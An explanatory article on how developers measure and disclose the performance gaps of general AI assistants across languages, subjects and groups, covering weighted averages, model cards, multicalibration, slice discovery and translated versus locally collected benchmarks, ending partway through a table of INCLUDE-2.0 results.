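# Subgroup performance disclosure for general AI assistants whose users are unknown

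## Why an average score misleads when anyone may be the user

Subgroup performance disclosure is the practice of publishing how well an AI system works for particular groups of people or kinds of request, alongside its overall score. The practice grew up around systems that did one job for a fairly well-defined set of people. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by contrast, are AI models that the public or other businesses can put to open-ended use, with no fixed task or audience. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), more than 1 billion people now use ChatGPT for writing, practical guidance, looking things up, coding and, increasingly, making and analysing images.

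Assistants are more reliable for some of these people than for others. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed survey of the research, cites an evaluation across 83 languages that found substantially lower performance in languages with non-Latin scripts and in languages with little digital text. In another study it cites, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. Both studies tested models older than today's, so the gaps may have narrowed, but a reader cannot tell from an overall score alone.

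An assistant usually has a provider, which makes a model available to others, and a deployer, which builds the model into a product or service. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and gives the payments company Klarna as an example of a deployer, because its customer-facing assistant runs on OpenAI's models. One company can hold both roles, as OpenAI does when it sells access to its models and also runs ChatGPT. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act instead calls a firm that builds someone else's model into its own product a "downstream provider", and an organisation that uses the finished system a "deployer". A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model and runs it for its own customers would be both.

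Developers test models mostly with benchmarks, which are standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks. The result is typically a single figure, such as the share of questions the model got right. Developers now commonly release a model with a system card (also called a model card), a document that gives these results and describes the model's tests, limits and safeguards. Disaggregated evaluation reports a score for each subgroup as well as the overall score. A subgroup can be a set of users, such as Yoruba speakers, or a set of requests, such as questions about medicine.

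The trouble with the overall score is arithmetical. It is a weighted average: if w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of the test that each group supplies, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the model's accuracy for each group, then

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Suppose a test has 950 questions in English and 50 in Yoruba. A model that answers 92% of the English questions and 40% of the Yoruba questions correctly scores 89.4% overall, less than three points below its English score. Whoever assembled the test also decided what share of the questions each language gets, and that share may not match the share of the product's users who speak it.

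### Where group-by-group reporting came from

Medicine began reporting results by subgroup before computing did. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require clinical trial results by age, race and gender, after trials with only male participants had led to overdosing in women. The best-known early case in machine learning is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. None of the three companies reported results on existing benchmarks for this task in their documentation.

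The two researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and had a dermatologist classify each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. Overall, the products were right for 87.9% to 93.7% of the portraits. They were wrong for 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

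Microsoft's figures show how the average hid this. The table lists Microsoft's error rate for each group, along with the group's share of the parliament portraits and of IJB-A, a US government face benchmark whose makers had aimed for geographic diversity.

| Group | Microsoft's error rate | Share of parliament portraits | Share of IJB-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 21.3% | 4.4% |
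| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 23.3% | 20.2% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 30.3% | 59.4% |
| Weighted average error | | 6.3% | 2.2% |

The 6.3% is the overall error that Buolamwini and Gebru reported. The 2.2% is what the same four error rates would average on a test with IJB-A's mix of people, where about 22 out of 500 are darker-skinned women. The product's overall error would have been about a third as high, even though its error rate for each group stayed the same. The 2.2% is only an illustration, because the IJB-A photographs are less carefully posed and actual error rates on them would probably be higher.

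A subgroup score is itself an average and can mislead in the same way. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% on darker-skinned people as a whole, but the rate was 0.7% for the men and 34.5% for the women. This is the case for reporting "intersectional" results, meaning results for combinations of characteristics. To check whether poorer photographs from some parliaments might explain the gaps, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, where image quality was consistent and skin types varied widely. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

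Later that year, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) turned this kind of audit into a reporting format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages, in which the developer states what the model is for and who should use it. The developer uses this to identify the relevant factors, which are the groups of people, equipment and surroundings for which performance may vary. The developer then reports results for each factor and for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible, and explains why any relevant factor was not tested.

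"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its intended uses include adding cartoon smiles to pictures, particularly for younger audiences. The card lists gender, age, race, skin type, camera and lighting as relevant factors, but gives results only for gender and age because the available photographs had no other labels. The model wrongly detects smiles more often in older men than in other groups. This is a small flaw in a toy for teenagers but a larger one in a tool that describes photographs to blind people, which the card also lists as a possible use. Stating the intended use therefore helps developers choose which groups to test and helps readers judge how serious a gap is.

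European law takes the same approach to the systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 13* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, requires the instructions for such a system to include, "when appropriate", its performance for the groups "on which the system is intended to be used". The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose.

### Why the recipe fails for a general assistant

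Every step of the recipe, including the choice of task, depends on the intended use, and a general assistant has hardly any specific intended use. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes how evaluators test a system with one purpose by running it on held-back data and comparing its outputs with the known outcomes. This works because they can predict what inputs the system will receive. Nobody can do that for a general assistant, so evaluators use collections of sample scenarios to test broad capabilities such as reasoning or linguistic understanding. The gap between two groups on one such collection is weak evidence about the gap on another. An assistant might do school arithmetic equally well in English and Yoruba but get drug doses wrong more often in Yoruba.

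OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English. Needs also differ between countries. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and concluded that ChatGPT served different local needs in each country. A provider therefore cannot assume that the groups and subjects that are important in one market are the same in another.

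When anyone may be the user, the average also lacks a clear meaning. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that no averaging rule suits every purpose, and that the rule should follow from the quantity the evaluator claims to estimate. For the smile detector, that quantity is accuracy among the people who will use the app. For a general assistant, it is unclear whose experience an 89% is supposed to represent.

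The audience also changes over time. OpenAI found that since July 2023 ChatGPT use had grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of active users. A provider that chose its test languages in 2023 by number of users would probably have left out all three.

Providers know a good deal about their users, as OpenAI's own figures show, but usage records are incomplete and arrive only after launch. OpenAI does not collect users' gender and estimates it from first names, leaving out names that are not typically masculine or feminine. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a study of 686,722 chatbot conversations from 227 countries, left out every country with fewer than 50 users to protect their privacy. This precaution is reasonable, but it excludes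 some of the places about which least is known. Providers could also ask people directly. Raman and colleagues support collecting more information about users' social groups, but warn that it can expose people such as noncitizens to surveillance. Usage records also lack an answer key, so they may show that Burmese speakers asked about medicines without showing whether they got correct answers.

The deployer is closer to the users and can often supply what the provider lacks, though late. *Multilingual Conversational AI for Financial Assistance* (2025) describes an Indian financial-advice service that its developers had built for English and then wanted to open to speakers of other languages. When they tested it on queries in Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati and mixtures of languages, its task completion rate fell by 20–45%. The component that interprets requests misread what users wanted, so the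 component that calls other software received the wrong inputs, and the final answer was irrelevant. Newer models may well do better, but even an accurate benchmark score for Hindi from the provider could not have revealed this chain of failures, because it arose in the product and not in the model alone. These developers ran the test because they had decided to serve new users, whereas a deployer whose existing users start writing in Marathi has no such decision to prompt a test.

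Raman and colleagues point out that tests before launch rely on assumptions about who the users will be and what they will do, and can miss failures that affect people absent from the early user base. One response is to let each reader choose the groups. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that overall scores obscure differences between domains, demographic groups and users' intentions, and proposes model rankings that people can re-sort by their own priorities. Developers then don't have to guess what every reader cares about, but the rankings still can't include a score for medical questions in Yoruba if nobody has tested the model on any.

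### Accuracy, treatment and cost

People often use "bias" for several differences that need separate measurements. One is a difference in accuracy, which means that the system gets more answers wrong for one group than for another. Speech recognition is a well-documented case, with systems consistently making more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Measuring this difference requires an answer key, or a judge who can tell correct answers from incorrect ones in the relevant language.

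An assistant can treat or portray groups of people differently even when every fact it gives is correct. It might suggest less ambitious careers to a user with a woman's name, or describe the people of some country only through stereotypes. Raman and colleagues observe that much of the research on generative AI has concentrated on harms of this kind. Researchers typically look for them by changing the name in a request, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the replies.

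Cost and speed can also differ by language. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and providers commonly charge businesses by the token. If a model's token vocabulary covers a language poorly, sentences in that language break into more tokens, so the same question costs more and takes longer to answer.

These differences can occur separately. An assistant could answer a Burmese speaker's tax question correctly and courteously at several times the English price, and more courteous replies would not correct factual errors in another language. One difference can also lead to another, as in Raman and colleagues' example of courtroom transcription, where recognition errors that fall mostly on one group of speakers can enter the official record and affect how the court treats them. The subject here is accuracy. Treatment and cost matter too, but combining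 all three in one fairness score would repeat the mistake of averaging unlike things.

### What a Yoruba speaker, a hospital and a regulator would need to know

A mother might ask an assistant, in Yoruba, about her child's fever. She needs to know whether its answers in Yoruba are about as dependable as its answers in English, and whether she would do better to ask in English, if she can, or to check with a nurse. She needs this information in Yoruba before she acts on the answer, and a table of 80 languages would not help her.

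A hospital that wants an assistant to explain discharge instructions is in a better position because it knows the task. It probably also knows which languages its patients spoke last year, though not who will arrive next year. But it lacks accuracy scores for each language on medical material, and a general Yoruba score may not apply to dosage instructions. It would also need to know how many questions each score is based on. A score from 30 questions might justify the hospital running its own trial, but not much more.

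The regulator wants to compare providers. If two providers each report a small gap between languages, comparing the figures is of little use unless the regulator knows which languages each one tested, what questions it used and which version of the model it tested. The regulator would also want a list of the untested languages, because a provider can make its gap look smaller by leaving out the hardest ones. For Yoruba, the accurate entry may be that nobody has run the test, and the mother and the hospital would need to know that too.

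## Choosing the groups when nobody can list the users

A provider has to decide to list Yoruba separately in its results before it can test an assistant in Yoruba or disclose that nobody has. If it has no list of intended users, it can group the requests instead.

### Sorting requests instead of people

An identity-based group consists of people who share a characteristic, such as women, Bolivians or people over 70. A request-based group consists of messages that share a property visible in the message itself. The main candidates for this property are language, script, language variety, the country a question refers to, subject, spelling and fluency. For example, "medical questions in Burmese" is a request-based group, and a message belongs to it no matter who typed it.

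Testers can collect Burmese medical questions without asking anyone for their ethnicity or nationality. A hospital can sort its own patients' questions in the same way and look up the matching score. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) require only that the system can tell whether a request belongs to a group when the request arrives. They had a language model sort some prompts by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prompt was about mathematics. They warn that the quality of these labels may vary with the model. It would probably be lowest in the languages the model handles worst.

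Request-based groups can still carry information about users' identities. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) note in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that language models readily infer an author's age, location and gender from text. A provider that labels its users' messages by dialect is in effect guessing their ethnicity, so it needs to protect those labels like other personal data. Labelling a set of test questions carries much less risk.

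The larger problem is that a property of the message, such as its language, can be a poor proxy for the person. Spanish speakers in La Paz and Madrid have different tax rules, emergency numbers and brand names for medicines. A score for English covers users in both Lagos and Ohio, but it will mostly reflect whichever country the testers had in mind. Recording the country a question is about helps somewhat, but someone who asks when tax returns are due often doesn't name a country.

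Dialect is a similarly weak guide to ethnicity. Many Black Americans do not write in African American English, or use it with friends but not with a chatbot. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) tested an autocomplete system by assigning hired workers to retype tweets in either African American or Standard American English. This measured how well the system handled the dialect, which may differ from how well it serves the people who speak it. Anthis and colleagues object to tests that rewrite standard English prompts in African American English because a realistic comparison would vary more than the writing style. People in different communities also ask about different things. A provider should therefore label such a score "questions written in African American English" rather than "Black users".

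### A grid with a million questions

A provider that wants a score for each of 91 languages in each of 29 subjects needs 2,639 scores. At 400 questions per score, enough to estimate each to within about five percentage points, the test needs 1,055,600 questions, and a competent speaker must check the answer to every one. Scoring standard and non-standard spelling separately would double the total.

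Grids of this kind tend to stay mostly empty. In the World Atlas of Language Structures, linguists record up to 192 grammatical features for each of 2,660 languages. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026), which turns the atlas into a test for language models, reports 76,475 entries, about 15% of the 510,720 possible. Coverage also varies widely between features, with data on 1,518 languages for one feature and only five for another.

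A provider therefore has to leave cells out, and any rule for choosing them will disadvantage someone. Keeping the cells with the highest expected use excludes some people whom the product already serves badly. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated this with two groups of users that began equal in size and received about equally accurate results. Users left in proportion to the errors they encountered, and the developer retrained the model on data from those who stayed. By chance, one group became slightly smaller, the retrained model became slightly less accurate for it, and after 500 rounds hardly anyone from that group remained. Real people have other reasons to stay or leave, but a provider that picks its test languages from usage records could overlook a group because the product's errors had already driven its members away.

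Ranking languages by number of speakers avoids that problem, because the number does not depend on how good the product is. But it leaves out small languages, and it can hide small varieties of large ones. For example, a count of all Spanish speakers does not show Bolivian Spanish separately.

Ranking uses by severity of harm keeps questions about drug doses and legal deadlines and drops those about recipes. But someone has to judge severity, usually at a distance from the users. Staff at the provider's head office may mistake a question about a crop pest for a gardening query when the person asking stands to lose a season's income. This rule also neglects the everyday writing and study help that many people use an assistant for, where each failure does little harm but failures may be common.

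Providers could also test where failure is most likely. Arčon and colleagues found that the amount of digital material in a language, such as the size of its Wikipedia, predicted models' accuracy better than its location or language family. If this also holds for ordinary questions, a provider would learn more by sampling languages with different amounts of digital material than by choosing one from each continent. The evidence is indirect. Their questions were about the grammar of languages, and the best model they tested, GPT-4o, is old and got 36.7% right.

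Whichever rule a provider adopts, it could reserve part of the budget for testing cells drawn at random from those it would otherwise skip. A few questions per cell would not give any group a reliable score, but the combined results could show whether the skipped cells contain a large problem.

### Groups that nobody named

Even a complete grid contains only the groups that somebody thought of. One can still work out how badly an assistant might be serving a group that nobody named. Let e be the share of all requests that the assistant gets wrong, and take any group that makes up at least a share a of requests. The wrong answers in that group cannot outnumber all the wrong answers, so

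error rate in the group ≤ e ÷ a

with a ceiling of 100%. If an assistant gets 60 of 1,000 requests wrong, its overall error is 6%. A group of 100 requests could contain all 60 failures, which gives an error rate of 60%. A group of 50 could consist of nothing but failures.

Some group always reaches this limit, because anyone can build one from the 60 failures and 40 successes. Every assistant with a 6% overall error rate therefore has a 60% error rate on its worst tenth of requests, whether its mistakes are spread evenly or all fall on Burmese speakers. Publishing that figure would only restate the provider's average. Restricting which groups count makes the worst-group score informative.

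*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) explains the restriction with a weather forecast. For ten winter days, a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain each day and another city 20%. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts were excellent. The mayor of the first city could still complain that 80% was much too high for her two sunny days, but nobody could have picked out those days beforehand. "The requests that the assistant got wrong" is the same sort of group, because nobody can pick out those requests before the assistant answers.

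They therefore count only groups that exceed a minimum size and that a fairly simple rule, such as a combination of four attributes, can pick out from the available data. "Medical questions in Burmese with non-standard spelling" would qualify if there were enough of them. Groups below the minimum size get no protection, which is a real drawback when the smallest language communities are among those most at risk.

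The minimum size also largely determines how much data the method needs. In their analysis, the number of labelled examples sufficient to protect every group on a list grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) ÷ (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where α is the error one is willing to tolerate and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the requirement. Halving the smallest share nearly triples it, and halving the tolerated error multiplies it by about 45.

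### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation is a training method meant to protect groups that nobody has identified. Developers supply training examples without group labels, a measure of loss (how bad the model's output is on each example) and a guess at the share of the smallest group worth protecting. They then train the model to do well even if the mix of examples shifts towards those with the highest loss.

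The version by Hashimoto and colleagues minimises the highest average loss that can result from reweighting the training examples within a fixed distance of the original mix. The distance is the chi-squared divergence, which grows as weight shifts from some examples to others. If the permitted distance is (1/a − 1)², the highest average is at least as large as the average loss of any group whose share of the examples is a or more. The procedure gives no weight to examples below a certain loss and extra weight to those above it.

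Their autocomplete experiment involved 1,000 workers and ten systems, trained with the standard or the robust method on different mixtures of the two dialects. They used the workers' answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. In the simulation, median satisfaction with the African American English task rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 under the robust method, and the share of users who would keep using the system rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Results for Standard American English fell slightly.

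The guarantee is tight when everyone in a group has a similar loss, but it is almost uninformative when answers are simply right or wrong. If 6% of answers are wrong and the smallest group is one tenth of the data, the permitted distance is 81. Reweighting the data until it contains only wrong answers takes a distance of about 16, so the upper bound on any group's error rate is 100%. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose in this way.

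Language models have a graded loss, based on the probability they assign to each word of a reference text, but a model can predict typical wording well and still get a dose wrong. Even for autocomplete, the loss was an imperfect guide, since workers' comments suggested they valued completed slang more than completed common words. Mistakes in the training data are also a problem, because an example with a wrong reference answer looks just like one from a badly served minority. The main drawback for disclosure is that the method does not identify the people whom the model serves badly.

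### Confidence that holds within each group

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, starts from a list of groups and concerns the confidence attached to predictions. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Multicalibration requires that match within every group on the list, including groups that overlap. For every group S and every confidence level v, it requires

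| average of (xᵢ − pᵢ) over the members of S with xᵢ = v | ≤ α

where xᵢ is the predicted probability for case i, pᵢ is the true probability and α is the tolerance. The definition allows exceptions for up to a share α of each group. For an assistant, xᵢ would be the stated chance that an answer is correct. Among Burmese medical answers with a stated chance of 80%, about 80% would have to be correct, and the same would have to hold for every other listed group and level.

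To achieve this, a developer needs the original confidence scores, the list of groups and a set of answers marked right or wrong. An algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest gap between confidence and actual success rate, weighted by the number of answers in it, and shifts those scores to match the success rate. It repeats this until every remaining gap is within the tolerance. This changes the confidence scores but not the answers. An assistant that is right 92% of the time in English and 40% in Yoruba can therefore pass if its confidence in Yoruba is suitably low. The service would still be unequal, but the low confidence would give Yoruba speakers a usable warning.

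Detommaso and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2024. They observe that a model might be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states, yet look well calibrated on average. They formed groups by clustering similar prompts or by having a model label them, and corrected the scores of four small models. Under their preferred method, the average calibration error fell from 0.126 to 0.009 on law questions but only from 0.089 to 0.064 on religion, and it rose slightly on a miscellaneous category. A known weakness is overfitting, because some combinations of group and confidence level contain so few examples that the algorithm can correct for chance variation. Their method reduces the problem by using larger bins and stopping early.

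Language is an obvious candidate for the list. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages, reports that English-centred models such as Llama 3 are calibrated only in English. It also reports that Aya, a model built to be multilingual, was overconfident in every language, including English.

Some useful groups would not appear in any table of languages and subjects. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, grouped answers by what the model wrote while reasoning, for instance whether it expressed uncertainty or went back on an earlier claim. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on four question sets. After calibration by topic alone, computer-security answers with a confidence of 70–80% had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% where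 the model had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the other 53 answers. Adding the reasoning-based groups cut the squared error of the confidence scores by 4.5% to 15.0%, depending on the question set.

These groups become visible only after the model has produced its reasoning, so they cannot help a hospital decide beforehand whether to use the assistant in Yoruba. They can still improve a warning attached to a particular answer.

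The method is hard to apply to open-ended text because it needs a clear right-or-wrong label for each answer. Detommaso and colleagues acknowledge that there is no sharp boundary around what counts as a fabricated answer, and they take the labels as given. A page of advice with one false sentence, for example, has no obvious label. The corrections are also reliable only for requests that resemble the labelled ones, and Fedorova and colleagues warn that a predictor tuned on trivia may do poorly on politics. They suggest using a more capable model, with caution, to supply missing labels. Expert labels are probably scarce for Yoruba medical questions, but the more capable model may have the same weaknesses there as the model whose answers it labels.

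### Searching for the groups where errors gather

Slice discovery instead starts from the model's errors and looks for what they have in common. Researchers supply test examples, a record of which ones the model got wrong, and either descriptive labels or numerical representations of the text. They get back a "slice", a set of examples with a high error rate, ideally with a rule or description that makes clear what is in it.

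*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ijner and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. GPT-5 wrongly said that Montreal is further north than London, and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south, although Paris is slightly further north. Both errors may come from a tendency to treat colder places as more northerly. Nobody drawing up a grid of subjects would have included questions comparing the latitudes of a cold city and a mild one.

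In Zhang and colleagues' method, a person confirms whether selected examples belong to the same slice, and a classifier learns to recognise the rest. They tested it on online comments using the internal representations of Llama 3.1. A few hundred labels were enough for the classifier to recognise comments about women or Christians. With fewer than 1,000 labels, the same set-up barely improved at recognising slices defined by readers' reactions, such as disagreement or sadness, although another classifier did better on disagreement. They attribute the difference to vocabulary, because comments about Christians share words and comments that sadden people often don't. A search of an assistant's errors would probably also find failures tied to a topic more easily than failures that affect, say, hesitant second-language writers across all topics.

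Errors are harder even to define in longer outputs. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing two models. It records the probability each model assigns to every word in a large collection of text, then searches for kinds of context in which one model predicts better. Another language model describes these groups of contexts, and the researchers discard incoherent groups. They found, for example, that larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and vernacular. The method shows where one model has an advantage, but both models could still give wrong answers there.

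Automated searches can also generate their own test questions, which adds a source of false alarms. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which presents one such system, notes that an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer can look like a model failure. Missed failures are as much of a problem, because a model may answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a few attempts per prompt may be enough to estimate the overall failure rate but still miss many prompts that sometimes fail.

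Anyone who compares enough groups will find one with a high error rate, even if the errors are random. To guard against this, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose that the auditor fix a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, before looking at the errors. The auditor then shuffles the yes-or-no labels among the questions many times to see how large a difference in error rate arises by luck, and keeps only properties whose differences are clearly larger. A property must also show a difference of at least ten percentage points, in the same direction, on held-back questions.

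They first tried this on 160 questions about linked tables, some designed to need more lookups than others. Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate was 65% on questions with long chains of lookups and 7.5% on the others, and the check confirmed the pattern. On samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks, an existing slice-finding tool reported groups with high error rates, but the check confirmed none of the properties the researchers had chosen to test.

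The model may still have served some kinds of question worse than others. In simulations with samples of these sizes, the procedure detected a real gap of ten percentage points less than 4% of the time. The gap had to be at least 36 points for the procedure to detect it in about 80% of simulations. So a provider that tests a few hundred questions and reports "no significant differences between groups" may have shown very little. Slice discovery is more useful for proposing groups, which the provider can then define precisely and test on new questions.

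### What a general model cannot promise

Anthis and colleagues argue that even with better measurement, a developer could not guarantee that a general model is fair to groups. Group fairness, in the technical sense, requires some rate to be equal across groups, such as the share of qualified applicants a hiring tool accepts. Checking this requires a specific population and a specific decision. A court system can adjust a tool that predicts reoffending to the people in its district, though the adjustment may fail in another district. Nobody can restrict a general model to one population in this way, and Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 result that no non-trivial model can be fair across all the populations it might be applied to.

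Different uses also have conflicting requirements. A lender may need to disregard an applicant's gender, but sex and pregnancy can be essential in medicine, and someone drafting an email about a conflict at work may want the model to take gender into account. Removing the information to suit the lender would damage the other uses, and removing everything that is sensitive in some context would leave the model with little information to use. Two components that each pass a fairness test can also produce unfair results when developers combine them.

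Anthis and colleagues say that they did not develop this argument mathematically, and they leave open to what extent a model could meet fairness criteria. The argument concerns guarantees across all contexts, so it does not rule out a model that answers a particular set of medical questions equally well in English and Yoruba.

Raman and colleagues accept that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for a model whose uses are unknown, for instance by requiring that one group's selection rate be at least 80% of another's. They ask providers and deployers to measure and disclose differences instead, which is a weaker but feasible aim. A provider can report that a given version of its assistant correctly answered 280 of 400 medical questions in Burmese and 360 of the same questions in English, without deciding what fairness requires or identifying all the users. Anthis and colleagues would probably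 not object, since they recommend evaluations tied to particular uses and want companies to share information about how people use their models.

Reporting a performance gap does not by itself close it. Raman and colleagues cite audits that led companies to change their models, and others that led to the suspension of predictive policing systems, but they add that disclosure does not guarantee accountability. Disclosure also leaves the choice of groups to whoever publishes the figures. Readers could detect that a provider had chosen groups to make its results look better only if, before running the tests, it had published its full list of groups and its reasons for leaving others out.

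## How a gap between languages is measured

A provider can compare its assistant's accuracy on medical questions in English and Burmese by translating English questions into Burmese, or by collecting questions that people wrote in Burmese and translating those into English. The two methods test different things and can give different gaps.

### Translating an English test

Three well-known translated tests are derived from MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, including US history. OpenAI's MMMLU has versions in 14 languages, and Global MMLU has versions in 42. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) translates a harder successor to MMLU that offers ten possible answers instead of four. MMLU-ProX has 29 language versions, including English, each with the same 11,829 questions.

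Using the same questions means that one language doesn't get an easier exam than another. It also makes the estimate more precise. If a model answers b questions correctly only in English and c questions correctly only in the other language, out of n, then

gap = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Questions that the model gets right in both languages, or wrong in both, cancel out. Say a model answers the same 400 questions in each language. It gets 360 right in English and 344 right in Spanish, with 28 right only in English and 12 right only in Spanish. The gap is 4 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.1 points. With two separate sets of 400 equally hard questions, the margin would be about 4.5 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

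The drawback is that a translated test keeps the content of the original. A Burmese version of MMLU still asks about US history and has nothing on Burmese law. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MuBench*, translated a group of English tests into 60 other languages and tried to reduce this problem. They used GPT-4o to flag questions that did not suit the culture of the target language, and dropped any question that failed in one language from all of them. This keeps the questions paired across languages and removes some of the American slant, but the remaining questions still don't test what a model knows about Myanmar.

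### Who translated the questions

Errors in translating or scoring a test can make a model's gap between languages look larger than it is. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that professionals had translated into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Some translations had changed the problem. One German version asked how many girls were in the scouts, when the English asked how many were not. The program that read the models' answers also misread French number formats, in which 2.000 means two thousand. Correcting both kinds of error cut GPT-5's gap between English and French from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions. Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 45.2% to 91.2% in Bengali, mainly because the program could now read Bengali numerals.

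Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, also found that translation errors are associated with lower scores, even after controlling for whether the model had answered the English original correctly.

Translating a test with a language model can also hide a gap between languages. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, gave 25 models the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation. The models choose among fixed options and do not write free text. In all 23 combinations of test and language, accuracy was higher on the language model's translation than on the human one, although only 12 of the differences were statistically significant. On Belebele, a reading test, average accuracy was 98.8% in English, 97.7% on the language model's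 translation and 94.1% on the human one. The gap between English and Tamil on that test was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the language model's. Du and colleagues suggest that language models stay closer to the English wording, which makes their translations easier for other models to process.

A reader therefore needs to know who translated a test and who checked it. For MMLU-ProX, Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated the questions and revised its own translations, and another company's models checked them for serious errors. Professional translators then rated 280 questions in each of 15 languages on a five-point scale, giving the Korean version 4.90 for accuracy and the Yoruba version 4.06. If translations are worse in the languages that models handle worst, part of the measured gap comes from the translations.

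Global MMLU is harder to interpret because it mixes work by professional translators, volunteers and Google Translate. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) points out that current models translate better than the older tools used to translate some popular tests. Sources disagree about how MMMLU was translated. Han and colleagues treat it as a human translation, while the paper on INCLUDE-2.0, a test described below, lists it as a machine translation.

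### Collecting questions where people live

For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) worked with native speakers and regional associations to gather over 220,000 local multiple-choice questions from school and university exams, professional certificates and regional licences such as driving tests. The questions cover 91 languages, 32 of them African, and 86 countries, in 127 combinations of language and country. Native speakers checked that the questions had been copied correctly and removed those that depended on a picture or table.

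The researchers then had GPT-5.5 translate every question into English and sort the questions into four types:

- universal ("region-agnostic"): the answer is the same everywhere, as in arithmetic or physics
- country-dependent ("region-conditional"): the answer changes from one country to another, as with speed limits or the voting age
- widely documented ("region-anchored"): the question concerns one place, but global reference works contain the answer, as with a major war
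- locally embedded ("region-embedded"): the answer is found mostly in local sources, as with folk instruments or lesser-known historical figures

The boundaries between labels are blurry. Two people who labelled a sample of 100 questions agreed on 76 of them, and GPT-5.5's labels matched theirs about 80% of the time on average.

The table gives results for the four commercial models and some of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The first figure in each cell is in-language accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly in their original language. The second is accuracy on the English translations. Both are macro-averages, in which every language counts equally.

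| Type of question | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemma 4-31B (open) | Qwen 3-32B (open) | Llama 3.1-70B (open) | Apertus-70B (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 81.1 / 75.5 | 78.7 / 76.0 | 77.0 / 76.0 | 72.1 / 73.2 | 70.9 / 72.1 | 64.3 / 71.6 | 56.7 / 66.8 | 41.4 / 50.6 |
| Country-dependent | 77.7 / 69.7 | 76.2 / 71.6 | 75.9 / 67.7 | 64.8 / 64.4 | 66.5 / 65.2 | 54.6 / 58.2 | 55.1 / 58.8 | 39.5 / 41.2 |
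| Widely documented | 86.4 / 81.7 | 86.1 / 82.5 | 83.3 / 82.2 | 79.4 / 80.4 | 80.0 / 77.9 | 62.7 / 72.6 | 65.4 / 73.0 | 45.1 / 55.5 |
| Locally embedded | 75.2 / 63.3 | 72.5 / 63.4 | 67.0 / 60.8 | 62.5 / 55.7 | 57.0 / 51.0 | 43.1 / 45.1 | 45.3 / 45.6 | 32.2 / 32.8 |
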